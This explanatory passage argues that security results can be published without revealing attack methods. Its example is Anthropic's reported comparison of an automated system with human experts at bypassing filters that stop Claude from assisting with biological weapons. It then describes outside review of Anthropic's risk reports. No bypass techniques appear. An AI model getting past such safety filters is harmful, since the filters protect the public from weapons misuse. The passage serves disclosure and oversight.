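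Anthropic has shown that a company can publish results about a defence without explaining how to defeat it. It compared an automated system with human experts at getting past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic reported that the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, but did not publish the successful methods. Publishing how often approvers or help-desk agents fail penetration tests would reveal no more to attackers than that result did.

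Anthropic's policy also offers a possible way to check such figures. For some risk reports, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must receive a nearly complete version and publish an assessment, including whether it was reasonable to withhold the removed material. At least 200 employees also see the full report and can object if the public version is misleading. The outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one. The policy doesn't require the reviewer to test staff, but Anthropic could include an independent tester's results in the report and let the reviewer confirm that the public summary matches them.
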